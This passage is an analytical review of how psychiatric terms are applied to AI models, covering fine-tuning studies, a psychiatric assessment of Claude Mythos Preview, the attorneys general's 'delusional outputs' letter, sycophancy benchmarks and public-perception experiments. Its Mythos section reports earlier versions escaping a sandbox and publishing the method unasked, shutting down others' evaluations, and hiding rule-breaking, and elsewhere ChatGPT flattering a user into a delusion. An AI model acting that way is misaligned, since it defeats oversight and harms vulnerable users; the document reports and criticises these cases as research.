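The second criterion is the hardest for language models because a model may be extrapolating from what people have written. Schulz and Scheuber test this by asking other companies' models to predict an experiment's result. If those models can predict it from general knowledge, the result can't show whether the tested model had a psychiatric state or was continuing a familiar kind of text.

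In a 2025 study, GPT-4 scored as highly anxious after a story about an event such as an ambush, and less so after a relaxation text. In a separate test, three models from other developers correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. The scores therefore can't be used as evidence that GPT-4 had an anxiety-like state, though the predictions don't prove that it lacked one, since a model with such a state might have given the same answers.

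Schulz and Scheuber also examined 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text included a test to rule out extrapolation. Two AI models rated the studies and gave the same classification to 41 of the 43, but no human has checked their ratings.

By these criteria, Khadangi and colleagues have good evidence of a cause, because they used the same chatbots in each interview style and the scores changed greatly. But they have not ruled out extrapolation. Most people would guess that a client confiding in a kind therapist admits to more anxiety than a respondent in a dry interview. A few hundred requests to other models would be enough to test whether they also predict a gap of 13 points.

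The interviews with Claude Mythos Preview had no comparable control. They show how one version of the model talked to one psychiatrist, which is useful to know if people will discuss their emotions with it, but not whether its calm manner comes from a stable inner organisation or from training on a constitution that describes a calm character. Someone who had read the constitution might have predicted much of the report's favourable assessment.

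The unfavourable part is more interesting, because Anthropic presumably did not want a model that felt compelled to earn its worth. Khadangi and colleagues found the same theme, that worth depends on usefulness, in the other companies' chatbots. It may be a common result of training models to be useful, or it may be what any good writer would invent for an assistant in therapy. Researchers could ask a base model to play a chatbot in therapy and compare its answers with those of the same model after post-training. If the theme were equally strong in both, training as an assistant would probably not be the cause.

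### Fine-tuning a model to choose as a depressed person might

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves in every conversation, whereas a role in an interview ends with that conversation. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* describes how Milano and Marocco (2026) used fine-tuning to produce patterns that resemble depression and paranoia. They had an AI model write 1,000 everyday situations for each condition, based on DSM-5 criteria. Each situation had two healthy and two unhealthy responses. They then trained small Llama and Qwen models to output only the number of an unhealthy response.

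The trained models also changed on tasks they had not practised. To complete "I feel", a Llama model trained on healthy choices was most likely to write "grateful", and one trained on depressed choices was most likely to write "tired". The researchers also calculated how likely the Qwen models were to choose the unhealthy answers on questionnaires for depression and paranoia:

| Choices in training | Depressed answers | Paranoid answers |
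|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 13% | 15% |
| Depressed | 88% | 26% |
| Paranoid | 23% | 92% |
| Random | 32% | 36% |
| Negative in general | 82% | 66% |

Training on depressed choices had little effect on paranoia, and vice versa. This is better evidence for using specific psychiatric terms than any interview, because it shows that a model can acquire one pattern without the other. The case is less clear for depression, because training on negative choices of any kind raised the depression score almost as much as training based on the clinical criteria, and the two results are within each other's margin of error.

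Milano and Marocco argue that their fine-tuned models were not acting, because an ordinary Qwen model told to "act paranoid" added reminders that it was an AI and the fine-tuned model did not. But fine-tuning can also strengthen a persona, as in the work on emergent misalignment, and a strong persona needn't include disclaimers. Milano and Marocco also say that they trained the models on behaviour and not on feelings. Yet one response a model had to choose, "I won't go. I'll just bring everyone down anyway", expresses a feeling as well as a decision.

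Milano and Marocco did not run Schulz and Scheuber's version of the extrapolation test for fine-tuned models, which would help explain the depressed answers. In this test, researchers put the training examples in the prompt of a copy that has not been fine-tuned on them, then ask it the same questions. If the copy gave the same depressed answers, exposure to text about depression would be enough to explain them.

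### "Psychologically settled" and the greatest risk

Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reported the psychiatric assessment under a subheading that called Mythos "the most psychologically settled model we have trained to date". Anthropic had written that this was "probably" true, and had based the judgement on all its welfare research, including measurements of the model's internal activity, not just the 20 hours of psychiatry in the headline. The article began more sceptically, with the phrase "Whatever the truth of this claim" about Anthropic's statement that the model was too capable for general release.

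The newsletter AI Fire went much further, telling readers that Anthropic had sent the model to therapy to prove that it was "ready for the world", and that Claude was "officially" the most settled model ever trained. But Anthropic had compared the model only with its own models, and had decided not to release it to the public.

A diagnosis of good health also frames the model's state of mind as the thing to worry about, and it suggests that nobody needs to do anything. But in the same document, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released, even though it was the best aligned on almost every measure. The company compared it to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire experts for harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong,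 and people tend to give it more freedom and watch it less.

Inside Anthropic, an earlier version escaped from a restricted computer during a test, as instructed, but then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another, told to stop one evaluation, shut down similar evaluations belonging to other people. In a few cases, a version broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic says it has not seen such severe misconduct in the final version. The psychiatrist found high impulse control and nothing antisocial in an early version, which may or may not have been one of these.

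Interviews were unlikely to reveal this kind of behaviour. The model tried to hide rule-breaking in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, so someone who observed 1,000 of them would have at most about a 1% chance of seeing an attempt. The attempts also happened while the model was using software tools, which it had no reason to use in therapy. Even Anthropic's automated safety tests had not shown how serious the problem was, because they did not reproduce long sessions on networked computers well.

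Developers also have an interest in the result, and they control the training that shapes a model's answers about itself. Anthropic published the unflattering findings along with the favourable ones, but another company could train its chatbot to sound contented and then publish a psychiatrist's positive report. A business deciding whether to connect Claude Mythos Preview to its servers would learn more from the record of what earlier versions did on Anthropic's servers than from a psychiatrist's report. Anthropic also advises against using the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

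## "Delusional outputs" in the attorneys general's letter

In a letter dated 9 December, state attorneys general (2025) told 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" from their AI products were endangering the public and might break state laws. They linked chatbots to several deaths, to poisonings and to hospital stays for psychosis. A letter from an attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, can be the first step towards a lawsuit. The 42 signatories came from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the list in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025).

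### The definition in a footnote

A footnote defines a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user". The definition includes anthropomorphic outputs, which make a chatbot seem human. One chatbot quoted in the letter wrote, "I'm REAL, and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU". Another reassured a worried user, "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'".

Unlike the psychiatric definition of a delusion, the footnote doesn't require a fixed belief. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a battle has therefore produced a delusional output, even if it corrects itself in the next line, although the same mistake by a person wouldn't count as a delusion.

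The letter also quotes a line from ChatGPT's conversations with Allan Brooks. The *Complaint* (2026) in the Florida Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI describes these conversations at length. Brooks, who had not finished high school, was musing about mathematics when ChatGPT told him that he had broken modern cryptography and should warn government agencies. When the agencies didn't reply, it said that a security agency was probably watching him. Whenever Brooks asked whether this was role-play, ChatGPT assured him that it was real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

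After several weeks, Brooks learned that ChatGPT had made up the whole theory. It told him, "You were right to challenge me." Someone with a delusion would probably have defended the theory. ChatGPT defended it while Brooks half believed it and dropped it when he stopped, so it was more consistent in agreeing with him than in its claims about mathematics.

The footnote's wording is closer to law than to psychiatry. The Florida complaint quotes the state's legal test for a deceptive practice, which must be "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. The attorneys general seem to have attached a psychiatric adjective to this legal idea. Their definition is also much broader, because it covers every false output and requires neither a reasonable consumer nor any harm.

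Although the letter calls outputs "delusional", it blames the companies. It says that developers may be accountable for crimes such as coercing someone into suicide. It doesn't suggest prosecuting an AI system, the possibility that interests Nerantzi.

### Sixteen safeguards

The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to 16 safeguards by 16 January 2026. The main ones would require a company to:

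- test models for potentially harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and publish the results
- recall a product if it cannot stop dangerous outputs of this kind
- accept independent audits that regulators can review, and let outside researchers test models before release and publish what they find without the company's approval
- promptly tell users who have been exposed to potentially harmful outputs
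- keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where people type
- log incidents publicly and set response times, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs
- separate safety decisions from revenue targets and name the executives responsible for safety.

Several other requests concern children. One is for companies to publish rules on when they will report a worrying conversation to parents, mental health professionals or the police.

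Most of the measures the letter asks for resemble what regulators ask of companies that make toys or cars, and none resembles treatment for a mental disorder. The letter's example of a good recall procedure is a checklist from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. In Entman's terms, the letter uses a psychiatric word to help define the problem but takes its remedy from product safety.

The breadth of the definition matters more in some demands than in others. The demands on testing, recalls and user notices cover only harmful or dangerous outputs. But the attorneys general also ask companies that detect sycophantic and delusional outputs to publicise the resulting changes to training data, fine-tuning and evaluation, and this demand has no such limit. Read literally, it could apply to a wrong date. The attorneys general presumably didn't intend that, but a company trying to comply would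 have to guess which outputs they meant.

### An explanation for flattery

The letter attributes sycophancy to training on human feedback, which can favour answers that match people's beliefs over accurate ones, especially if it gives too much weight to short-term signals such as thumbs-up clicks. The letter cites OpenAI's account of what went wrong with the flattering GPT-4o update.

Delusional outputs have no equivalent explanation. Sycophancy accounts for some of them, such as the falsehoods a user would like to hear, as in Brooks's case. It is a poor explanation for the fictitious court cases in the Florida complaint, since the lawyers who relied on them wanted real cases, and one was fined $10,000. Human-like outputs have other causes, including developers' choices about how warm and personal the assistant should sound.

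Under the first safeguard, companies would give the people who rate answers training on sycophantic and delusional outputs. This might well reduce flattery, but it would do less about a fictitious court case that looks genuine to the rater, and nothing about a friendly manner that the company wants to keep.

### Could a developer test for it?

A developer could test for each part of the definition using a different method. To find false outputs, it could ask the model questions with known answers. To find misleading ones, it would have to study what people believe after reading them, because a true statement can mislead one reader and not another. To find human-like outputs, it could count claims to have feelings or a body, but it would first have to decide whether to include phrases such as "I'm happy to help".

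Combining these into a single score could be harmful. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 40 are false, 10 are true but misleading, and 500 are accurate but contain a phrase like "I'm happy to help". If all three kinds count as delusional, the score is 55%. The developer could reduce it to 5% by deleting the pleasantries, without correcting any of the 40 false answers.

It is easier to test the narrower question of whether a model goes along with a user's delusion. For *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user gradually becomes deluded and then asks for help to act on the delusion. The user states the delusion openly in half of the conversations and only hints at it in the rest.

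Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the replies. It gave 0 for challenging a delusion, 1 for continuing without confirming or denying it, and 2 for endorsing it. It used a similar scale for helping with harmful requests, and counted how many of six replies in each conversation advised the user to seek help or support. These are the averages:

| Model | Endorsing delusions (0–2) | Helping with harm (0–2) | Advising support (0–6) |
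|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| o4-mini | 0.81 | 0.59 | 2.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.26 | 0.76 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

The average delusion score over all replies was 0.91, which could mean that the models were nearly always neutral. The spread of the scores rules this out. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of replies that scored 1 and 2, the reported mean of 0.91 and standard deviation of 0.88 give:

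p₁ + 2p₂ = 0.91

p₁ + 4p₂ = 0.88² + 0.91² ≈ 1.60

Solving these gives a p₂ of about 0.35 and a p₁ of about 0.22, so the models endorsed the delusion in roughly 35% of replies and challenged it in roughly 44%. The models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on detecting alarming words.

The test is limited because all eight models are now old, one clinician wrote and checked the conversations, and real users don't follow a script. But it gives developers something specific to improve, and the large gap between the best and worst models suggests that improvement is possible.

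The test measures something different from what the footnote defines. If a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him asks how to cover his windows with foil, a model could give accurate instructions, saying nothing false, and still score badly if it ignored the reason for his request. The test would not penalise a model for getting the date of a treaty wrong, although that is a delusional output under the letter's definition. The letter's definition of sycophancy, which includes "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", is much closer to what Au Yeung and colleagues measured.

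### "AI psychosis" and the delusional chatbot

"AI psychosis" is a popular name for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen in people who talk to chatbots a great deal. The letter uses "delusional" in this sense, to describe users, when it says that chatbots "encouraged users' delusions or assured users that they were not delusional". But it also applies the word to outputs and models. One heading refers to "Sycophantic and Delusional GenAI", and one safeguard would have companies report areas where their models could exhibit "delusions".

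Some headlines attributed the symptom to the chatbots rather than their users. GigaLaw ran the headline *State Attorneys General Warn Companies About 'Delusional' Chatbots* (2025) above a summary that quoted the phrase about users' delusions. Halder's *OpenAI, Google Under Fire, US Attorneys General Demand Urgent Fix* also changed the symptom, referring to "Hallucinating Chatbots". TechCrunch's *State attorneys general warn Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, and other AI giants* described audits that would "look for signs of delusional or sycophantic" ideation, a clinical term for forming thoughts, but the letter's request for audits doesn't mention delusion.

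Lawyers and officials were more careful with the word "delusional". Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a law firm's note, used it but described the outputs as "dark patterns" (manipulative design) that could make companies liable. Pennsylvania's press release did not use the word and asked for "more quality control".

The difference affects what people think needs fixing. "Delusional chatbot" suggests a machine with false ideas, which its maker could fix by making it more accurate. If the delusion is the user's, accuracy is not enough, because an accurate chatbot can still encourage the delusion of someone who is becoming ill. Its maker would also have to examine how it responds to the same person over days or weeks.

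Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that the term "AI psychosis" is misleading even when it refers to users. They object that it groups together people with different conditions. Schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease can each lead someone to believe that the neighbours are spying on them, and each may need different treatment. A shared belief about chatbots is likewise a poor basis for a diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues define AI psychosis so broadly that it covers any psychiatric symptom that starts or worsens after heavy use of AI. Nielsen and Osler point out that this would include worry and insomnia in someone with an anxiety disorder and no psychotic symptoms.

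They also doubt that the condition is new, and see the chatbot as providing new content for an old kind of delusion. People have had delusions about technology for at least two centuries. In 1810, a doctor described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him.

The alternative term "AI-induced psychosis" assumes a cause that nobody has established. Nielsen and Osler say there is no systematic research yet, only case reports, anecdotes and commentary. They suggest that if chatbots could make healthy people psychotic, so many people use chatbots that doctors would be seeing many more cases. This argument counts against a common effect but not a rare one. If one in every 100,000 users became psychotic, there would be 1,000 cases among 100 million users, and doctors might not notice them among their other patients.

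Some researchers compare a user's relationship with a chatbot to *folie à deux*, in which a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to someone close to them. This comparison treats the chatbot as the person with psychosis. Nielsen and Osler reject it, writing, "The AI is not insane". They think a chatbot may still be dangerous because it seems to offer another person's view of the world but mostly reflects the user's own. A chatbot that always agrees may gradually weaken the user's contact with a shared reality, which a friend who disagrees helps to maintain.

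Their paper also gives the best argument for keeping the term. A striking phrase draws public attention to companies that released persuasive products with little regulation, and it may be one of the few ways to put pressure on them. But the effect may not last. They note that OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable after public criticism, then made it friendlier again within weeks when users complained that it was cold.

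### An earlier official borrowing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already borrowed the psychiatric word "confabulation" in 2024. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, voluntary guidance on managing risk, lists confabulation as one of 12 risks and defines it as the production of confidently stated false content that may mislead or deceive users. In medicine, people who confabulate fill gaps in their memory with things that didn't happen, without intending to deceive anyone.

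NIST's term is easier to use than the attorneys general's. It covers only false content that is stated confidently, and NIST explains that this happens because models predict likely text, which is sometimes untrue. NIST lists people's tendency to treat AI systems as human, or to become emotionally attached to them, as a different risk, so a developer can test for each problem separately.

NIST mentions "hallucination" only as a colloquial name for the same errors. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo had objected to that word in a 2023 article, *False Responses From Artificial Intelligence Models Are Not Hallucinations*. They pointed out that a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, whereas a language model has no senses and its errors do have something like a stimulus, namely its training data and the user's prompt. They also thought the usage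 could stigmatise people who hallucinate.

"Confabulation" avoids the mistake about perception, but like "delusional", it still compares a program to a patient. The attorneys general used "delusional" in a letter that criticises companies for making chatbots seem human.

### What officials wrote in 2026

OpenAI's public reply shifted the focus from ChatGPT's outputs back to its users. According to California Insider's *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, the company said it shared the attorneys general's concerns and was training ChatGPT to recognise "signs of mental or emotional distress". Microsoft declined to comment. No company's formal response, due in January, seems to have become public.

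That month, Kentucky, whose attorney general had signed the letter, sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. It was the first lawsuit by a state over an AI chatbot. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), the state claimed that the characters "encouraged delusions and harmful behavior" and that the company misled families about safety. The legal claims concerned consumer protection and privacy. The article also mentions an inquiry that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had opened the previous September, and describes its subject simply as the effects of chatbots on children.

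New state laws also use plainer language. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reports that California and New York regulate "AI companions", defined as systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship by asking for and remembering personal details. Companies must tell users they are talking to a machine, and must have procedures to prevent harm. Both states passed these laws in 2025, so the December letter can't have prompted most of that work. By February 2026, one organisation was tracking about 70 chatbot bills. One model bill would classify chatbots as products and set rules for liability. A lawyer quoted in the article called the letter "seminal" because it showed that more than 40 attorneys general expected companies to act. The article says the letter is about outputs that encourage users' delusions, which is clearer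 than the letter's own definition.

Florida sued OpenAI in June. In its complaint, the state writes that users have "delusions" and that ChatGPT "hallucinates" fictitious court cases. It also repeats a board member's remark about "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so the psychiatric label with the strongest moral judgement describes a person rather than the AI. (Altman has described himself as honest and trustworthy.) The legal claims use ordinary terms, such as deceptive practices, failure to warn and negligence. Florida treats ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotional language as false claims that the product has human characteristics, whereas the letter had classed such language as delusional.

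Eight more states, five of which had signed the letter, sued OpenAI on 14 October. Iowa's lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of "encouraging paranoia", according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises the states' claim that OpenAI builds users' trust and then abuses it by "reinforcing users' delusions". West Virginia, one of the four states that led the letter, says that OpenAI misled the public about how much it prioritised safety (Schulz, 2026, *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws*). OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users and wanted rules that applied to the whole industry.

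The psychiatric vocabulary therefore remained in use, but mainly to describe what happened to users. A practical reason is that calling ChatGPT delusional would not help a state prove what its consumer-protection law requires, such as a practice likely to mislead a reasonable person.

The lawsuits also gave a different cause for the sycophancy. The letter said that training can produce it "in ways unintended by the developer", whereas Florida alleges that OpenAI designed it to keep people talking, because longer conversations bring in more data and subscriptions. Under Florida law, a company can owe up to $10,000 for each violation if it knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI could therefore owe penalties even for an unintended fault if it kept selling the product after learning about it. OpenAI's internal records of how it used thumbs-up data to train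 GPT-4o, and of when staff first reported the flattery, could show which account is more accurate.

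## How psychiatric labels affect the people who hear them

Some headline writers changed the attorneys general's phrase "delusional outputs" to delusional chatbots, but nobody knows how this wording affected readers. No published experiment seems to have compared people's reactions to the same description of an AI system with and without a psychiatric word. The closest evidence comes from experiments on human-like descriptions of AI and from research on how people judge a defendant whom an expert calls a psychopath.

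### Experiments on human-like wording

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans with no background in computer science, and most of them read articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Some read a version that described the systems in human terms, and others read the same content without that language. For example, some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including one on Anthropic's blackmail experiments.

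Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers analysed answers from the 815 who passed a reading test. The table shows the average change among those who read about language models and those who read about dangers. The first three rows use five-point scales, and the last row uses participants' rankings of the user, the developer and the AI from 1 (most responsible for a harm) to 3 (least).

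| Question | Human-like wording | Plain wording | Articles on dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.13 | +0.13 | −0.40 |
| Safety testing works | +0.18 | +0.27 | −0.32 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| Rank of the AI's responsibility | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.07 |

Only the question about society was the same before and after, so in the other rows the differences between columns are more informative than the changes. Hou and colleagues calculated how much better the data fitted "no effect of wording" than an effect of plausible size. With both technologies combined, "no effect" was clearly the better fit on 12 of 13 measures. For the AI's responsibility, the data were 7.3 times more likely if wording made no difference. For language models alone, the results on the AI's responsibility and on losing control were inconclusive.

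These results apply only partly to psychiatric labels. "Think" is a mild word in a neutral explainer, whereas "psychopath" is a moral judgement and a warning. The reading test also excluded careless readers, while many people see only the headline of a story about a psychopathic AI. The articles on dangers did change people's minds, but they differed from the others in content as well as wording.

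*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) also reports that wording made little overall difference to trust. In its experiments, 954 people repeatedly chose which of two AI products they would trust more, one described in human-like terms and one not. When choosing for themselves, they picked the human-like description 51% of the time, but the preference varied by product. Human-like descriptions made recommendation software and personal assistants more appealing, but in one of the two experiments they made drones less appealing.

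Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, found a larger effect in Germany. They gave 862 people a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. The article emphasised either progress or risk, and described the chatbot in human-like terms (warm and empathetic), machine-like terms (precise and objective), or neither. In the risk version, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale and the human-like one raised it by 0.28, although the second increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the progress version, the machine-like description made no difference and the human-like one lowered trust by about 0.12.

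Wording may therefore matter more in worrying stories, where psychiatric labels usually appear. But both descriptions were compliments, and an insult could have a different effect. Many participants may also have been inattentive. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but they relaxed this rule before analysing the data because it would have removed 73.5% of the sample.

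Larger changes to a message can affect policy views too. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports a nationally representative survey in which people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures of menacing film AIs made no difference. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental impact reduced support for regulation among 2,142 Americans. Those messages made different claims about AI, so the result can't show how changing a single word would affect people's views.

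### The "psychopath" label in court

Courtroom experiments vary the psychiatric label, but they apply it to a person rather than an AI. Participants read about a defendant, and some are told the defendant is psychopathic. They then judge how dangerous and treatable the defendant is or what the sentence should be. Palo Alto University's *Concerns regarding the potential negative effects of the psychopathy “label”* summarises Colleen Berryessa and Barclay Wohlstetter's 2019 meta-analysis of 22 such studies.

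They reported effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Compared with no diagnosis, the psychopathic label had these effects:

| Judgement of the defendant | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| More dangerous | 0.58 |
| Less treatable | 0.30 |
| Deserves a harsher sentence | 0.17 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.58 means the average person who saw the label gave the defendant a higher danger rating than about 72% of the people who didn't see it did. For a *d* of 0.17, the figure is 57%, where 50% would mean no effect.

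Berryessa and Wohlstetter found that the effects of a psychopathy label differed only slightly from those of other psychiatric diagnoses, and the differences were not significant overall. Much of the effect may therefore come from having any diagnosis. If this also holds for machines, "psychotic AI" might frighten people about as much as "psychopathic AI", though it might not lead them to blame the machine as much. Participants gave psychopathic defendants harsher sentences than psychotic ones, possibly because they thought someone who had lost touch with reality was less responsible.

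The label raised perceived danger only slightly when it appeared alone, but more than five times as much when the text also described psychopathic traits. News stories about AI often include both the label and a description. Articles about Norman, for example, printed its captions about violent deaths. Those captions might alarm readers just as much without the word "psychopath".

The effect of a label also depends on who hears it. Among people who work in criminal justice, the only significant effect was on perceived danger. Members of the public showed significant effects on nearly every judgement, but not on perceived danger when the label was compared with no diagnosis, which was the largest effect overall. The figure of 0.58 is therefore a poor guide to how newspaper readers would react to a labelled AI.

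Another reason for caution is that psychopathic traits in people tend to go with indicators of dangerousness, according to the research review *Psychopathy and dangerousness*. Jurors who infer danger from an accurate diagnosis therefore have some evidence for it, but readers who infer it from "psychopath AI" don't, unless the system has been shown to behave that way. Machines also don't receive prison sentences or therapy, so researchers would have to ask about other responses, such as retraining the system or taking it off the market.

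### Metaphors in policy

In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a weapon and a tool. None of the headings names a mental disorder. Maas argues that metaphors can influence which technologies people develop, which effects researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, which remedies policymakers consider and how courts apply the law. For example, describing AI as a product suggests regulating it under product-safety rules, which may miss risks that arise during development.

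Maas describes a 2011 experiment on how metaphors for crime affect policy preferences. Participants who read a text calling crime a "beast" leaned towards tougher law enforcement, while those who read one calling it a "virus" gave more weight to measures resembling public health. Most of the "virus" group still preferred law enforcement, but by a smaller majority. A metaphor may therefore change some people's preferences without changing the majority view.

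Psychiatric labels could work in the same way, since "psychopath" suggests containment and "delusional" suggests treatment or correction. But they could also have less effect, because people already have their own ideas about AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) studies how the public sees AI through the metaphors people choose for it, and some see it as an assistant or companion. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may give little weight to a headline that calls it a psychopath.

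### Why polls can't isolate a label

Americans are worried about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys based on random samples, including ones by Pew and Ipsos, and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included questions about human survival and regulation.

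| Survey in 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, 37% in between |
| Ipsos, October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |
| Quinnipiac, September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
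| Quinnipiac, September | Will AI do more harm or good in your day-to-day life? | 53% harm, 34% good |
| Quinnipiac, September | Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so? | 52% people, 33% AI agents |
| Quinnipiac, September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |

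(The questions are shortened.) None of the polls compares people who had heard a psychiatric label with similar people who had not. Even if a poll asked who had heard one, people who follow AI news closely would be more likely to say yes, and they may have other reasons to worry.

Changes in opinion over time can't isolate the effect of labels, because people encounter the labels and the events they describe together. In Pew's surveys, concerned people outnumbered excited people by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. During those years, people began using chatbots, read about blackmail experiments and heard that AI might take their jobs. Pew also changed how it introduced the question. The Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey followed warnings about "rogue AI agents", according to its release, and that phrase describes an event with a loaded word.

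According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If alarming vocabulary were the main cause, concern should have risen in both groups, unless liberals had heard much more of it. Politics seems at least as likely an explanation.

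### Does the machine take the blame?

Psychiatric labels could lead people to blame an AI system instead of its developer. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* makes this argument about language that describes AI in human terms generally. Responsibility seems less clear when people say that a system "decided" something than when they say that a company configured, tested and released the system.

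Whether blame shifts from a company to its AI may depend on how researchers ask about it. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises experiments by a researcher named Joo, some of which made an AI seem more human by giving it a name, age, height and hobby. People who saw a more human-like mind in an AI blamed it more. They blamed the company less when they had to divide blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

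When people divide a fixed amount of blame, giving more to the AI leaves less for others. Rating each party separately is closer to how the law often works, since a court can hold several parties liable. But in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that when people blamed either a human or a machine more, they blamed the other less. They also found that people blamed whichever one had broken a norm. This suggests that a story should make clear what the developer did wrong, whatever it calls the system.

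Hou and colleagues had people rank the parties and found no shift in blame, though a ranking should make one easy to see. Some other experiments have found that people blame the company less when the AI is the subject of the sentence, so the question remains open. The attorneys general's letter suggests that officials, at least, can use a psychiatric word and still hold companies responsible.

### Stigma

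Psychiatric labels for AI could also harm people who have the conditions, as Østergaard and Nielbo argued about "hallucination". *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”* (Hatem, Simmons and Thornton, 2023) makes a similar objection and recommends "AI misinformation" instead. This term avoids the comparison with patients, but it can suggest an intention to mislead.

The term "AI psychosis" affects users more directly. Nielsen and Osler worry that people who are very attached to a chatbot will hide this from relatives and doctors, who are best placed to notice if something is wrong, for fear of being called psychotic. They point out that attachment can be a predictable response to a product designed to encourage it. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) adds that sensational coverage could cause a moral panic and lead people to treat ordinary experiences as illness, which would draw attention away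 from users who have suffered serious harm.

These arguments are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether reading about a "psychotic" AI makes people think worse of someone with psychosis. The effect of one article is probably small. Readers may also not connect the AI with people who have psychosis, just as someone who calls the weather "schizophrenic" may not be thinking of people with schizophrenia. Still, a small effect could matter if millions of people see such language repeatedly, and it would harm people with mental illness, who have no say in how companies build AI.

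### The case for vivid words

A vivid label may also get people to notice a real danger. Maas reports an argument that campaigns to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained support by emphasising the terrible injuries these weapons cause. The same approach worked less well against "killer robots", possibly because campaigners against mines could point to people who had already lost limbs, while the worst harms from autonomous weapons were still hypothetical.

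The comparison suggests that vivid language works best when evidence supports it. The term "AI psychosis" is based on cases involving real patients and lawsuits, while "psychopath AI" was based only on a captioning program. Nielsen and Osler argue that "AI psychosis" puts pressure on companies, which is the opposite of the worry about blame.

Defenders of vivid labels still have to show that the label adds something to a clear account of the facts. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, people who read articles about the dangers of AI became more worried. But the articles combined facts with alarming comparisons, such as one with nuclear weapons, and nobody tested a version without the comparisons.

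### An experiment to isolate the label

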